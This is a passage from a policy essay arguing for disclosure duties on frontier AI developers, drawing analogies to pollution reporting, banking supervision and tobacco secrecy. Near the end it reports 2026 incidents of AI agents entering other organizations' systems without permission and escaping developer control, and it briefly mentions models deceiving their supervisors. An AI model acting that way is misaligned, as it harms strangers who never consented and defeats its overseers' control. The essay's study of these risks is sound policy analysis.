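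Bank examination is the closest precedent for embedded evaluators at AI companies, except that a bank can't choose its examiners. It also shows how confidential oversight can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time, and depositors couldn't have known about the warnings.

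### What publishing pollution figures achieved

Researchers have studied the Toxics Release Inventory for decades, partly because it began suddenly. Nobody in the United States had tracked toxic emissions before 1987. By the first deadline, in July 1988, more than 19,000 plants had submitted over 74,000 reports (EPA 2015).

The EPA released the figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day, and that their shares did worse than the market's movement would have predicted. Investors had evidently learned something new. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

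Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out a statistical weakness in the share-price studies. The studies treated each company's loss as separate evidence, but the figures for every company came out on the same day, when other news could have moved many of the shares together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil refiners. This is a reason to have less confidence in Hamilton's result for the other industries, though it doesn't overturn it.

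Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999 (Currie and Schmieder 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*). It is harder to say whether the air got that much cleaner, because the plants supply the numbers themselves. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) surveyed plants by telephone and found that changes in operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions, which suggests that most weren't just changes in reporting. But disclosure may not have caused all of them, since a plant that makes less of its product also pollutes less.

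Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the readings. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real measurements, where the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, so plants probably weren't estimating those emissions accurately. The lead figures later became more accurate, according to Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

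The figures can't be mostly made up, though, because they predict babies' health. Currie and Schmieder found that babies did worse when reported releases in their county were higher, and that the effect was larger for chemicals known to harm development. They estimated that reported falls in three chemicals could account for about 3.9% of the decline in infant mortality over the period.

Bui's evidence on refineries suggests that much of the fall in emissions was a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that if publication helped, it probably did so mainly because state and local governments used the figures to regulate.

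This fits the earlier evidence that disclosure works best when it reaches people who can make a company change. It also suggests that AI disclosures will be less useful where nobody can check them. An air monitor can sometimes reveal that a factory understates its emissions. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that outsiders can hardly verify a developer's description of its training data by studying the finished model, since a model can memorize a text without repeating it. Outsiders would have even more trouble checking how much research a model does inside the company.

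### Companies that hid what they knew

By the 1950s, independent researchers had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies had found the same in their own research. In 1954, according to Bommasani and colleagues, manufacturers paid for public statements stressing that the science was uncertain, while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually made the companies' research public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with state governments, which cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

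Oil companies did something similar. A 1968 report for their trade association warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly called such predictions speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean that AI companies share these motives, and they note that many developers have published safety frameworks. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could be an existential threat, a franker warning than tobacco companies volunteered about cigarettes. But a company can acknowledge a general danger and still hide the test results that show how serious it is.

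Secrecy about AI could in one respect do more damage than secrecy about tobacco did, because nobody outside a developer can count how often an unreleased model has deceived its supervisors. The public first learned of the danger of smoking from doctors, who could count lung cancer deaths among smokers without the manufacturers' help.

### Why some companies have to disclose more

Three features seem to explain most of the differences between these industries: how badly a company could hurt people, especially those who never dealt with it; whether outsiders could see the danger in time; and how much people depend on the company.

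| Company | Who could be badly hurt | Can outsiders see the danger in time? | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software firm | Mostly customers | Often, by testing the product | Usually, by switching |
| Drug maker | Patients | Rarely, without a trial | Not easily, if they need treatment |
| Chemical plant | Neighbors | Rarely | Only by moving away |
| Bank | Depositors, and others if the trouble spreads | Rarely, since bad loans can look like good ones | Hardly, in a wider crisis |
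| Frontier developer | Customers, and possibly a great many strangers | Often for public models, rarely for internal ones | They can avoid the product but not its effects on society |

A company doesn't need all three features to owe special disclosure. The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, but drug makers still have to disclose a lot, because patients can't tell whether the drug caused their symptoms. Severe harm alone may not be enough. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted flights around the world. The failure was obvious within hours, so the public didn't need a special reporting law to find out about it.

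Frontier developers share the first feature if their own warnings are even roughly right, but they share the second only in part. Thousands of researchers can test a released model, which they can't do with an experimental drug. For an internal model, outsiders are much like a bank's depositors, who can read the accounts but not the loan files.

Dependence is the weakest of the three similarities so far. A customer who dislikes Claude can use a rival's model, or none, and a developer's failure wouldn't stop people from paying their rent the way a banking crisis might. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that once AI is widely used, individuals can't opt out of its effects on society, whereas they can protect themselves in a car by wearing a seat belt. Dependence will also grow if hospitals and governments come to rely on a few companies' models.

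No single industry is the right comparison for everything a frontier developer does. An app that summarizes emails is ordinary software, even if it runs on a frontier model. A company that tests whether its new model can help design a virus is more like a drug maker running a trial. A company that uses a secret model to build its next model is more like a bank with a large and risky loan book.

### Harm that has happened and harm that people predict

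Defenders of parity can reply that legislators imposed special rules on drug makers, chemical plants and banks because those industries had hurt people. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The right-to-know law followed the Bhopal disaster. Thousands of American banks had failed by the time Congress created deposit insurance in 1933. The worst harm that people expect from AI has only been forecast. If a frightening forecast were enough to justify special rules, legislators could burden almost any new technology, and forecasters would face no penalty for being wrong.

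This is a serious objection to treating AI models like drugs, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them. It is less convincing against disclosure, because people often can't measure a harm until companies disclose something. Bhopal showed what one accident could do, but Currie and Schmieder could estimate the effect of routine releases on babies only because plants had been reporting them for years. The tobacco companies had measured the harm themselves. If lawmakers can't demand a company's data until they have proof of harm, and the proof is in that data, the company can delay them for a long time by withholding it.

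Governments have also acted on forecasts of harm before. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health began requiring the laboratories it funded to get advance review of many experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No such experiment was known to have hurt anyone. The rules didn't bind private companies, although some followed them voluntarily. Within a few years, experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, and the agency relaxed the rules considerably. Critics of AI regulation could fairly cite this as a false alarm, but scientists kept working under the rules, and the information they gathered helped to show that looser rules would be enough.

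AI has already caused some harm. In several incidents that came to light in 2026, frontier developers' AI agents entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of these incidents themselves. According to Merken and Scarcella, outside researchers then identified more that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI.

The known damage was tiny compared with Bhopal, and a skilled human hacker could have done much of it. The incidents show that an agent can escape its developer's control and harm strangers who never agreed to the risk. They don't show that a model will help someone start an epidemic, or that AI research is about to speed up tenfold. Outsiders evidently can detect some of these intrusions, but a victim may not be able to tell that the intruder is an AI agent, or whose it is, whereas the developer could determine both from its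 logs.

That is enough to justify a rule like the one for emergency chemical releases. A developer would have to promptly warn the people affected and couldn't refuse by claiming a trade secret. Like the duty that Heath's argument supports, the rule could apply to every company, so even a defender of parity could accept it. The incidents give weaker support to regular reports on internal models, because most of the dangers those reports would cover are still only predicted. But at least one of the predictions, that developers could lose control of their own agents, has begun to come true.
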